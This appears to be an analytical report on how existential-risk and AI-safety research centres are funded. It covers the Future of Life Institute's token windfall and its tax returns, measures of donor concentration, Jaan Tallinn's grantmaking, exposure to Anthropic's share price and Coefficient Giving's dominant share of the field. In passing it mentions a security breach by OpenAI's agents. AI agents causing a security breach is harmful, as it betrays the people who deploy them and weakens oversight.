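The institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He donated money from tokens he had received unasked. In 2020, anonymous developers launched a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu on Ethereum and sent about half of all the tokens to Buterin's public wallet, which brought the token publicity. When its price soared in the spring of 2021, his tokens became worth a fortune on paper. He gave large amounts to charity, including the institute, and destroyed most of what remained.

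Writers usually value his gift to the institute at $665.8 million. The figure comes from the institute's 2021 tax return, which listed $665,882,523 in non-cash contributions, according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*. This was the tokens' value when the institute received them. Charities normally value such gifts at the market price, but nobody can sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of a thinly traded token at that price, because each large sale pushes it down.

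The return shows the effect. The institute's total revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million, well below the value of the gift alone, and the lines that make it up explain why:

| Line on the 2021 return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Non-cash contributions | $665,882,523 |
| Other contributions | $4,647,936 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 |
| Net loss on sales of assets | –$123,558,439 |
| **Total revenue** | **$549,531,672** |

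If the whole loss came from the tokens, they were worth about $542 million to the institute after its sales that year. Buterin, who publicly objected in 2026 to the institute's later course, says it realized roughly $500 million. His figure is compatible with the tax return, particularly if the institute still held some tokens at the end of 2021 and they later lost value. A figure between $500 million and $542 million is a better measure of the institute's resources than $665.9 million, which is the paper value of what Buterin gave up.

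The accounts tell less about how the institute sold the tokens. Form 990 asks for the total gain or loss on sales, not for the date and price of each one. The balance sheet at the end of 2021 gives a rough picture of what the institute held by then:

- $335.0 million in "other securities", a category that includes private investment funds
- $123.9 million in "other assets"
- $68.5 million in savings and temporary cash investments
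- $9.6 million in cash

Any of the middle categories could include cryptocurrency. For instance, the institute's accounts listed $25,031 in digital assets at the end of 2023, and Siviq shows the same amount under savings and temporary cash investments on the institute's tax return. The institute held only $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022, so it had sold or passed on almost all its cryptocurrency within about nineteen months of the gift.

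Besides Buterin's tokens, the institute received $4.6 million in contributions in 2021. That was more than it had raised in any earlier year, but less than 1 percent of the tokens' value.

### How $537 million became $11.6 million

The institute began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. The Future of Life Institute accounts for the change as follows:

| Item, 2022 | Amount |
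|---|---|
| Net assets at start of year | $537,063,467 |
| Donor contributions | $21,898 |
| Dividends and interest | $4,357,514 |
| Grants to charitable organizations | –$372,709,520 |
| The institute's own programs | –$5,143,597 |
| Management and general costs | –$1,185,936 |
| Losses on investments | –$150,826,323 |
| **Net assets at end of year** | **$11,577,503** |

The investment losses alone equaled 28 percent of the opening balance. ProPublica's summary of the tax return includes only the $90.0 million lost on sales of assets, because the form counts a loss as part of revenue only once the owner has sold. The accounts also include a $60.8 million fall in the value of assets the institute had not sold. This difference in how losses are counted also explains why the institute's revenue for the same year is $4.4 million in the accounts and minus $85.6 million on the tax return.

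The grants are a larger puzzle. The institute's own programs and administration cost $6.3 million in 2022, so a grant budget of $372.7 million looks out of all proportion. Finding the recipients requires some detective work, since Kindora's list of grants has the wrong years. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five grants to American organizations in 2022 and four in 2023, and gives the percentage by which the institute's giving fell from 2023 to 2024. Only one way of dividing Kindora's grants between the years fits these figures. It puts the following five in 2022:

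- $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation
- $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation
- $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, for a conservation project
- $161,865 to Good Ventures, for fellowships in machine learning

The last grant is unusual because it went to the donors behind Open Philanthropy, which had itself funded the institute. Grantable's chart of annual giving stops at $79 million, but these five grants total $191.8 million. The difference is the $112.6 million in securities included in Lightcone's grant, so the site apparently counts only cash.

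That leaves $180.9 million, almost half of the year's grants, with no named recipient in these databases. The money may have gone abroad. Form 990 reports foreign grants by region, and its public version omits the recipients' names. For the institute's 2024 return, for example, Siviq shows $665,111 in grants to sub-Saharan Africa and $331,550 to Europe, with no recipients named. The accounts include the $180.9 million with the other grants to charitable organizations, so nothing in them suggests that it went missing. But someone assessing the institute should check the foreign-grants schedule in the full 2022 return, then ask the institute who received the money.

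### Who controls the new foundations

The $187.6 million for the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation went to organizations closely tied to the institute. Lightcone's 2022 return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists four voting directors: Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who has also given money to the institute. All four sit on the institute's five-member board, along with the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. Lightcone disclosed that Tegmark, its president, and Chita-Tegmark, its treasurer, have a family relationship, and it counted only one of its four directors as independent.

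Lightcone exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, and it confirmed on its return that a majority of its directors also make up a majority of that foundation's board. Cause IQ, another database of American charities, shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving $25,025,000 in 2022, which matches the institute's grant exactly. At least half of what the institute's accounts record as "grants to charitable organizations" in 2022 therefore moved between bodies run largely by the same people. Charities commonly keep investments in a separate supporting organization, and these three disclose their connection, but the $372.7 million does not measure how much the institute gave to others.

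Lightcone had no employees in 2022. It ended the year with $147.7 million, of which $129.5 million was in publicly traded securities and most of the rest in hedge funds and shares of private companies. A search for "Lightcone" returns results for both this organization and Lightcone Infrastructure, a different one that runs the Lighthaven event venue. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists grants from Open Philanthropy to Lightcone Infrastructure of $4.5 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023.

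Lightcone's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. According to Lightcone's return, the grant set up a donor-advised fund, and Lightcone "closely advises and monitors the distribution of the funds". The institute had given the same community foundation $10 million in 2021 and described the purpose in almost the same words. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* shows two further grants from Lightcone to the community foundation, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million. Together, the institute and Lightcone gave it $30.75 million. That money probably came from Buterin, and the institute's directors probably advise on who receives it next.

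Such funds can make a particular grant hard to trace, as with the institute's $1 million grant to CSER, recorded in July 2023. Kindora does not name the University of Cambridge as a recipient. The institute made $9.9 million in grants in 2023, and the four grants that Kindora and Grantable together list for that year account for all but about $918,000. The institute therefore cannot have paid Cambridge the whole $1 million directly in 2023. It may have spread the payments over several years, or the money may have come from a donor-advised fund. CSER's own records would show how the grant was paid.

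Salaries require the same care. The institute paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022. Its returns for 2023 and 2024 list no pay to him from the institute itself, but ProPublica shows that related organizations paid him $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024.

### The $4.25 million gap in 2023

The institute's accounts for 2023 show $4,874,714 in donor contributions. But according to InfluenceWatch's summary of the EU register, the institute reported an income of $624,714 for that year, including $600,000 donated by one person. The difference is exactly $4,250,000.

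Kindora's list of Lightcone's grants includes one to the institute for exactly $4,250,000. The accounts treat Lightcone as a donor because it is a legally separate charity. The institute's public figure leaves Lightcone out because the money came from Buterin's earlier gift, which the institute had already counted as income in 2021. Both figures are defensible, but $624,714 is more useful for judging dependence on donors because it counts only new money from outside. All but $24,714 of that came from the one large donor.

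The institute also gave Lightcone $6,511,558, one of its four grants for 2023 and more than it got back. It ended the year with net assets of only $1.2 million, less than one month's spending. Its directors also controlled a foundation with well over $100 million, so a reader who calculated reserve cover from the institute's accounts alone would wrongly think it was close to collapse.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

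The same pattern appears on a larger scale in 2024. Of the $21,136,620 in contributions on the return, only $86,620 is listed as "all other contributions". The remaining $21,050,000 matches another grant from Lightcone to the dollar, so the total could be mistaken for a strong recovery in fundraising. The version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page that covers 2024 lists $85,000 in income from individual and new donors against $17 million in spending, and describes the rest as drawn from "our endowment".

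That version of the page also listed grants as 49 percent of spending and included a warning that its figures were approximate and unaudited. On the tax return, grants were $7.5 million of $17.4 million in spending, or 43 percent. Adding $990,295 in service contracts related to grants brings the share to 49 percent, so the page probably used a broader definition of grants. The institute also spent $1.9 million on advertising that year and paid $277,827 in lobbying fees, so Buterin's gift was by then financing public campaigns as well as research.

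The table shows all five years, in millions of dollars. It separates outside donors from Lightcone, which the institute's accounts and tax returns both include in total contributions.

| Year | From outside donors | From Lightcone | Total spending | Of which grants | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.53 | – | 16.1 | 13.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 0 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 11.6 |
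| 2023 | 0.62 | 4.25 | 16.3 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 0.09 | 21.05 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 46.2 | 26.7 | Not stated |

The Future of Life Institute's spending rose sharply in 2025, to $46.2 million, according to the current version of its *Finances*, which the institute says draws on audited statements. That total included $26.7 million for grants, $6.5 million for contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million for media and outreach, and $5.0 million for staff. Its *2025 Grants* lists only some of the recipients, because the institute made many of that year's grants through separate calls for proposals.

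The updated page omits the figure for new donations and states only that the institute did "limited fundraising" and covered the difference from "our funds functioning as an endowment". It also mentions more than 1,800 donations since the institute's founding, up from 1,500 in the earlier version. The number of donations is a poor guide to who pays, since donations in 2024 covered only about 0.5 percent of that year's spending.

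The institute had total assets of only $6.3 million at the end of 2024, so it must have obtained about $40 million elsewhere to spend $46.2 million the next year. Lightcone is the obvious source. Kindora's summary of a later Lightcone return appears to list Lightcone's total assets as $174.4 million. That is more than it had at the end of 2022, despite the grants it had made since, which would imply large investment gains.

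"Funds functioning as an endowment" is an accounting term for money that a board has chosen to treat as an endowment but may spend completely, so how long it lasts depends on the board's choices as well as on investment returns. On Form 990, an organization must say whether it holds this kind of endowment, either itself or through a related organization, and if it does, report the fund's opening balance, gains and withdrawals. The institute answered no for 2024, and Lightcone answered no for 2022. They may have read the question narrowly, but the public therefore has no yearly statement of the fund that pays most of the institute's bills.

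The institute's 2025 return should show, on the line for related organizations, how much of the year's money came from Lightcone. With an extension, the institute can file that return as late as November 2026. Lightcone's return for the same year should show what is left.

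## Measuring how many independent donors a center has

Anyone who has a list of a center's funders and amounts can turn it into a few numbers, and use them to compare two centers or the same center in different years. Four measures cover most of what a director or funder needs:

- The largest funder's share is that funder's money divided by the center's total income over the same period.
- The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all funders' shares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where s₁ is the first funder's share of income, s₂ the second's, and so on. It equals 1 when one funder pays everything.
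- The effective number of funders is N = 1/H. It gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.
- Reserve cover is R/M, or unrestricted reserves divided by monthly spending.

Suppose three funders provide 50, 30 and 20 percent of a center's income. The index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number is 2.6. Squaring the shares gives small donors very little weight. A center with one funder at 90 percent and ten more at 1 percent each has eleven funders but an effective number of only 1.2.

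Two centers can have the same largest donor share but different effective numbers of donors. If one funder pays half of a center's income and a second funder pays the other half, the effective number is 2. If fifty donors split the other half equally, it is 3.9. After losing a funder that paid half its income, the first center would lose all its remaining income if one more donor left, while the second would lose only a fiftieth of it.

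A funder's share of a center's income also depends on the period over which its grants are counted, because grants often arrive in one payment and last for years. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted the Future of Humanity Institute £1.62 million, when the institute's yearly income was about £1 million. If the grant came on top of that income, Open Philanthropy's share is 62 percent when the whole grant is counted in the year it arrived, and 35 percent when it is spread over three years. Spreading a grant over the period it pays for usually measures dependence more accurately, but the same rule should apply to every funder.

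### The Future of Humanity Institute's figures

The 2018 award to the Oxford institute makes a good test of the measures because its records are incomplete in the usual ways. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Open Philanthropy paid the award evenly over three years.
- Other funders went on giving £1 million a year, roughly the institute's whole income in 2017.
- The institute spent all the money it received.
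- Its unrestricted reserves stayed at £1.327 million, the level it planned to reach with the 2017 grant.

If the institute received the whole award, Open Philanthropy paid about £4.5 million a year out of £5.5 million, or 82 percent. The effective number of donors also depends on how the other £1 million was divided, which no public record shows. If it all came from one funder, the index is 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70 and the effective number is 1.4. If it came from many small donors, their squared shares add almost nothing, so the index is 0.67 and the effective number is 1.5. The true figure must lie between 1.4 and 1.5. When one funder gives this large a share, the split among the others hardly changes the effective number.

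The size of the award matters more. The table gives results for the sum committed at the start, the larger sum committed later and the maximum.

| Amount of the award received | Per year | Open Philanthropy's share | Effective number of funders | Reserve cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 million | £2.0 million | 67% | 1.8–2.3 | 5 months |
| £9.1–9.8 million | £3.0–3.3 million | 75–77% | 1.6–1.8 | About 4 months |
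| £13.4 million | £4.5 million | 82% | 1.4–1.5 | Under 3 months |

The assumed income from other funders is probably too high for the years from 2020, when the faculty froze fundraising. If the others' giving had dropped to £500,000 a year, the full award would have made up 90 percent of income. Some of the £1 million may also have been Open Philanthropy's own money, because Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants to Oxford researchers. The faculty's hiring limits would lower Open Philanthropy's share, since the institute could not spend all that it was offered. Even in the lowest row, though, one funder pays two thirds of the institute's costs. Open Philanthropy itself seems to have seen the value of other income, since its follow-up questions for the 2017 grant included whether the institute had succeeded in applying for other grants.

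#### Growth and the reserve

The institute's reserves would have lasted 16 months at its 2017 spending, but they cover less than three months at £5.5 million a year. The institute would have needed about £7.3 million in unrestricted reserves to keep 16 months of cover. A donor who pays for new posts but adds nothing to reserves therefore leaves a center less able to survive if funding stops, even though it has more money than before.

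Reserve cover measures how long a center could last if all its income stopped at once, which is rare. A director worried about one donor can instead divide reserves by the monthly gap that donor would leave. With the full award, losing Open Philanthropy would have left a gap of £375,000 a month, which the reserves would have covered for about three and a half months. A center can last longer by cutting the posts the donor paid for, but staff have contracts and notice periods, and three months is little time to find another funder. The Oxford institute was in a less precarious position than the bottom row suggests, because its budget never grew to £5.5 million.

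### One donor behind several names

These calculations make a center's donors look more diverse than they are when one person's money appears under several names, because squaring four small shares separately gives a much lower total than squaring their sum. Combining all funders whose money comes from the same person before calculating fixes this. Jaan Tallinn's giving shows why this takes some work.

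Tallinn helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he came to believe around 2008 that advanced AI could endanger humanity. He then helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute. He also invested in cryptocurrency and young technology companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He put about $60 million into Anthropic in 2021 and 2022.

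Outsiders can only estimate Jaan Tallinn's wealth. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev valued his fortune at €474 million in its 2024 ranking, a figure it repeated in *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). In September 2026 its estimate was €10.3 billion, which put him first in the country. Much of the increase came from including his stake in Anthropic, which *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid* (2026) explains the newspaper had never counted before. After Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, the estimate rose to €15.5 billion.

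Jaan Tallinn's giving has been far smaller than his fortune, and he has published more about it than most donors do. In 2020 he pledged that for five years he would give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum platform. That price was $2,100 in 2024, so his minimum was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that he funded $51 million of grants that year, plus $2 million for administration and software. The pledge ended with 2024, and he announced no new minimum. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his fortune in case advanced AI arrived soon, he said he did not.

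Not all his gifts go to existential-risk research. Fortune (2020) found that he had given 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020 to Faculty, a London AI company in which he was an early investor. The gifts were worth about $750,000 in total at the time and were for work on present-day problems such as algorithmic bias.

#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's main channel for grants is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 and recommends which grants to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists him as the only source of money for every award in the 2025 round.

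In the first stage of the process, evaluators called speculators can make small, quick grants to applicants. The 2026 round had about 40 speculators, each with a budget of around $250,000, according to Shapira (2026), who took part as an evaluator in the later stage. The fund calls these later evaluators recommenders, and there were twelve in 2025. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. For example, they might value a center's first $100,000 highly and its third $100,000 hardly at all. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.

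Tallinn then similarly sets out how much he values letting each recommender direct more money. The fund's software combines his figures with the recommenders' figures to calculate a grant for each applicant. It also creates an artificial thirteenth recommender by averaging the judgments of the other twelve. Tallinn can make final adjustments to the amounts.

In 2025 the process produced recommendations of $34.33 million, well above the fund's advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Some early grants turned out larger than the final recommendations, so the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million. It estimated $20 million to $40 million for 2026, most of it due late in the year. Longterm Wiki puts the fund's total since 2019 at $141 million, but gives too little detail to check the sum.

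The twelve recommenders provide some independence of judgment. Six formed the main group, while one group of three focused on fairness and another on freedom. The groups disagreed sharply about some applicants. The main group recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California AI-safety organization, while the freedom group recommended $1,561,000, so an applicant that fails to convince one group can still do well. The recommenders can also support work outside Tallinn's stated priorities, according to the fund's text as Granted AI reproduces it.

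But Tallinn chooses how much influence each recommender has, and if he stopped paying, all twelve would have nothing to allocate. It therefore makes sense to count them as one donor when judging whether the money will continue, even if they count separately when judging who controls the choice of projects. The fund also has a small committee that makes grants without applications, whose members are Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters.

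The recommenders come from a small field. One of the 2025 recommenders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped run CSER. Neither CSER nor the Future of Life Institute appears in the published list of 2025 awards, which covers most of the round. Tallinn's money did reach Oxford, where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative received a $311,000 recommendation.

#### How four funders become one

A recipient's accounts may name neither Tallinn nor his fund. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups, received about $1.2 million for three of the 2025 projects, including $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The lab could reasonably thank the charity that paid it, the fund that recommended the grant or the donor who provided the money. If it thanked all three, a reader might think it had three funders.

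Suppose a center receives £250,000 from each of six funders: Tallinn himself, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a donor-advised fund, a research council and a family foundation. Counted separately, each provides 17 percent, and the effective number is 6. But if the money from the first four all came from Tallinn, his share is 67 percent. The index is then 0.67² + 0.17² + 0.17² = 0.50, and the effective number falls to 2. If the center had only the first four funders, it would fall from 4 to 1.

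Combining names automatically would be a mistake, however, because the Berkeley charity can receive money from other donors and a future round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund may have several funders. The center's finance office should ask each intermediary who paid for the grant. If the intermediary won't answer, the office should calculate the effective number with the names combined and with them separate, and give the range. CSER's list of ten funders for 2019 to 2024 includes both intermediaries, so Tallinn could have funded the grants from one, both or neither in any given year.

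The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify. Its recent grants count as Vitalik Buterin's money when we measure donor concentration, but Tallinn sits on its board. If a center received money from both the institute and Tallinn, it would have two sources of money, but Tallinn would have a say in both.

Matching pledges also affect the count. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28 percent, were promises to match what recipients raised elsewhere. Tallinn introduced them to encourage applicants to raise money more widely, because the fund's grants had become "ridiculously contested". If he pays m dollars for each outside dollar, his share of the combined sum is m/(1 + m). At the fund's example rates of 0.5, 1 and 3, that is 33, 50 and 75 percent. These shares are correct only if the outside money originally comes from someone other than Tallinn.

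### Fortunes that rise and fall together

The effective number overstates independence when funders' wealth depends on the same thing. Several of the field's donors own shares in Anthropic, so a center that correctly combines names belonging to the same donor and counts three separate people could still lose funding from all three at once if the company's value fell.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also took part, through Open Philanthropy, according to a CNBC report summarized in NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The company's founders and staff own many of its other shares, and some have promised to give large sums to charity.

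Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, having sold shares to investors at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. By 26 November they were trading just below $83, Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*.

The table shows how these prices affect two possible sources of donations. It starts from the reported values at $83, assumes nobody sells any shares, and adds a case in which the price falls to half the offer price.

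| | Share price | Tallinn's estimated stake | 80 percent of the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $15.6 billion | $112 billion |
| First trade | $111.50 | $21.0 billion | $150 billion |
| First day's close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion | $131 billion |
| Half the offer price | $41.50 | $7.8 billion | $56 billion |

In one week, Tallinn's stake in Anthropic fell more than $5 billion below its value at the first trade. That drop is about a hundred times what he gave away in 2024. These estimates are based on a holding of roughly 1.15 percent, but his exact holding isn't public. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of the stake's value differ by billions of euros.

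#### Wealth and giving

A fall in a donor's wealth doesn't have to reduce the donor's grants. At the first trade, the Anthropic stake made up about 94 percent of Tallinn's estimated fortune of $22.4 billion, so his wealth depends almost entirely on the share price. But his 2024 giving of $51 million is only 0.3 percent of the stake's value at the offer price, and would still be less than 1 percent if that price halved. His pledge for 2020 to 2024 also depended on the price of ether rather than Anthropic's share price. If ether's lowest price in 2024 had been half as high, his minimum would have been $21 million instead of $42 million.

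Tallinn's available cash is a more immediate limit on his grants. Some holders of more than 0.5 percent of Anthropic may have to wait up to a year before selling shares, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. If the full restriction applies to Tallinn, he will have to fund his grants from other assets until late 2027, even if the share price rises.

From the outside, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna seem less exposed. Their fortune began with Facebook, and Good Ventures has about $10 billion in assets, according to the Observer. A spokesperson said that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, which they haven't identified, to avoid profiting personally. That matters for conflicts of interest, but a nonprofit holding the shares still has less to give when their price falls. Outsiders can't calculate how much of the couple's future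 giving depends on the shares without knowing the size of the holding.

The founders' giving depends on Anthropic much more directly, because their pledge is a share of their stock. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and that portion was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. The company's filings support the figure. Each founder sold $280 million of shares, about 1.4 percent of his or her holding, which implies holdings of roughly $20 billion each and $140 billion for all seven. Before the IPO, a single investment round in May 2026 more than doubled each founder's fortune to $16.6 billion, Forbes estimated in *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*.

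Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into a charitable fund called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, so the gift and the match both lose value if the price falls.

#### What the flotation changes

Before November 2026, most of this wealth was only an estimate of what a private company's shares might sell for. The shares now have a public price, and their owners can sell them or give them to charity once the restrictions end, which for many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will be in the spring of 2027. A center could then hope for gifts from dozens of new donors.

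Nobody knows how much of the money will reach existential-risk research. The founders' pledges are voluntary and they can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The same article reports that more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least 10 percent of their income to charity. Those promises are better evidence of giving habits than a paper valuation, but they involve much less money. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors.

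Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents. The example shows how much one funder matters to Redwood, but not that the grant came from AI shares, since Coefficient's main donors were rich before Anthropic existed.

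A center that gained many donors from one company would score very well on the standard measures. If 100 Anthropic employees each provided 1 percent of its income, its effective number of donors would be 100, but a collapse in Anthropic's share price could reduce all their gifts in the same month.

#### Three funders and one share price

Suppose a center spends £1.2 million a year, has £300,000 in unrestricted reserves and receives £400,000 a year from each of three funders. The largest funder's share is 33 percent, and the effective number of funders is 3. Assume each funder gives a fixed fraction of their wealth, so a grant halves if the funder's wealth halves.

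If the funders made their money in unrelated businesses and one fortune halves, the center loses £200,000 a year, or 17 percent of its income, and its reserves can fill that gap for 18 months. If all three hold most of their wealth in the same company's stock and the price halves, the center loses £600,000 a year, or half its income, and the reserves last six months. The effective number is 3 in both cases before the fall. It is still 3 afterwards in the second case, because each funder still provides a third of the income.

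A simple check is to calculate the index again, grouping income by the donors' assets instead of by donor. In the second case, all the income depends on one company's shares, so the effective number of assets is 1. If a donor has several main assets, the analyst can divide each grant among them in proportion to their value, as far as public estimates allow.

Statistics offers a more general version. Suppose that n funders give equal amounts, their giving varies equally from year to year, and each pair has the same correlation ρ, a number that is 0 when their giving varies independently and 1 when it moves exactly together. The center's income is then as steady as it would be with

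n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent funders. For three funders, the result is 3 when ρ is 0, 1.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 1 when ρ is 1. There are no good estimates of ρ for the donors in this field, and few have published enough years of giving to produce one. The formula is still useful for testing a plan. A director who hopes to become safer by adding a fourth funder from the same company can see that with ρ at 0.8, the figure rises only from 1.15 to 1.18.

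### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Even a center that gets nothing from Coefficient Giving has reason to know how much of the field's money it controls, because that determines how many alternatives exist if another funder leaves. No official total exists. The best available estimate comes from adding up what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025, and it puts Coefficient's share at about 72 percent:

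- Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million.
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund accounted for about $35 million.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million.
- Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funders gave just under $30 million in total.

These sums come to roughly $554 million. Treating each funder as independent gives the field an effective number of 1.9.

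The figure for Coefficient covers its public grants from two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Its share could be too high, because some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, or too low, because Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish. The amounts for several smaller funders are guesses, and a grant that passes from one funder to another can appear twice. The total leaves out governments, universities' own money, AI companies' internal research and many individual donors. If the other funders gave twice as much as the list shows, Coefficient's share would be 56 percent.

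Longterm Wiki gives a lower share, about 60 percent of external funding for AI safety, but doesn't explain its method. It also puts Coefficient's spending on AI safety at about $50 million in 2024. An eightfold rise in one year would be unusual even for a fast-growing funder, so the two counts probably define the field differently. Based on this evidence, a fair estimate of the share for 2025 is 55 to 75 percent.

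The estimate covers only AI safety, so it is a poor guide to funding for research on engineered pathogens or nuclear war. It also treats Coefficient as a single donor, although Coefficient now works with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. How much of the $400 million came from those other donors is not public. Whoever supplies the money, Coefficient alone still decides on a center's application to it.

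Coefficient's share may fall even as its giving grows. Plans and early figures for 2026 suggest that it could give about $1 billion out of $1.8 billion, or 56 percent, which would raise the field's effective number to about 2.7. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Most of the projected growth outside Coefficient comes from Longview, at about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, at about $250 million. The Longview figure is its total for the first half of the year, doubled. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI, so its grants would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on the value of AI companies.

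## Testing whether donors shaped the research

A donor who provides most of a center's income could influence its research, but income figures don't show whether that happened. Open Philanthropy wanted more work on AI and engineered pathogens, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did more work on both after Open Philanthropy began to fund it. The list of grants doesn't reveal whether the institute changed its research because of the money or was already moving toward those topics.

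### Why a center's topics match its donor's interests

There are three main explanations for a match:

- Influence: the donor changed the work, and without the money the center would have studied something else.
- Selection: the donor looked for a center that already did the work and paid for more of it.
- Self-censorship: researchers who expect to need the donor's money avoid subjects or conclusions they think the donor would dislike. The donor may never know.

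A center can also influence its donors. Sandberg writes that effective altruism took many ideas from the Oxford institute, including its concern with existential risk, and in turn influenced how the institute chose topics. Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute, had earlier helped develop its research program, writing a 2014 institute report on technological risks with Bostrom and others.

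The explanations predict different things, so a reader with access to the right records can often tell them apart.

| Evidence | The donor changed the work | The donor chose a center already doing it | Researchers censored themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The subject appears after the money, or while the center is applying for it | The subject was there years earlier | Awkward subjects disappear before any donor complains |
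| Grant papers | The donor's comments change the proposal | The donor praises published work | Colleagues advise against publishing |
| Similar centers without the donor | They don't take up the subject | They already differed from the funded center before the grant | They publish criticism that the funded center doesn't |
| After the donor leaves | The subject shrinks even if other money is available | The center seeks other money to continue it | Staff take up subjects they had avoided |

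A donor may have shaped a center's research even if the center was already studying the subject before the donation. If two of a center's ten researchers study AI and a donor pays for twenty more, AI's share of the staff rises from 20 percent to 73 percent. A list of the center's research areas would be the same before and after, so it is better to count staff or papers by subject for each year.

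Comparing a funded center with a similar one that did not receive the grant helps separate the donor's effect from events that affected both. Suppose biosecurity rises from 5 percent of the funded center's papers before the grant to 25 percent afterwards. At the other center, it rises from 5 to 15 percent over the same years because of a pandemic. The estimated effect of the grant is (25 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 10 percentage points. The reliability of this estimate depends on the assumption that the two centers would have changed by the same amount without the grant.

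Donors can also shape a whole field by choosing which centers to fund. If a large funder supports only centers that share its outlook, each center can truthfully say that no donor changed its work, while groups with other outlooks close or never start. This matters most in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the philanthropic money.

### What studies of other funders found

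Economists have tried to separate influence from selection in medical research, where there are enough scientists to compare. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with scientists who held grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. The institute supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them choose their topics. The NIH had shorter review cycles and expected defined results.

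Hughes picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would have overstated the effect of its money. The study instead gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes appointees, and compared how each group's output changed. Appointment raised a scientist's publications by 39 percent and publications among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The appointees also moved into subjects new to them. A private funder can therefore change what people study without choosing the subjects.

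In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for specified topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a large amount of expected funding. If the same holds at existential-risk centers, donors will change what a center studies mostly by paying for new people rather than by redirecting established researchers, so the dates and job descriptions of new posts are good places to look for influence.

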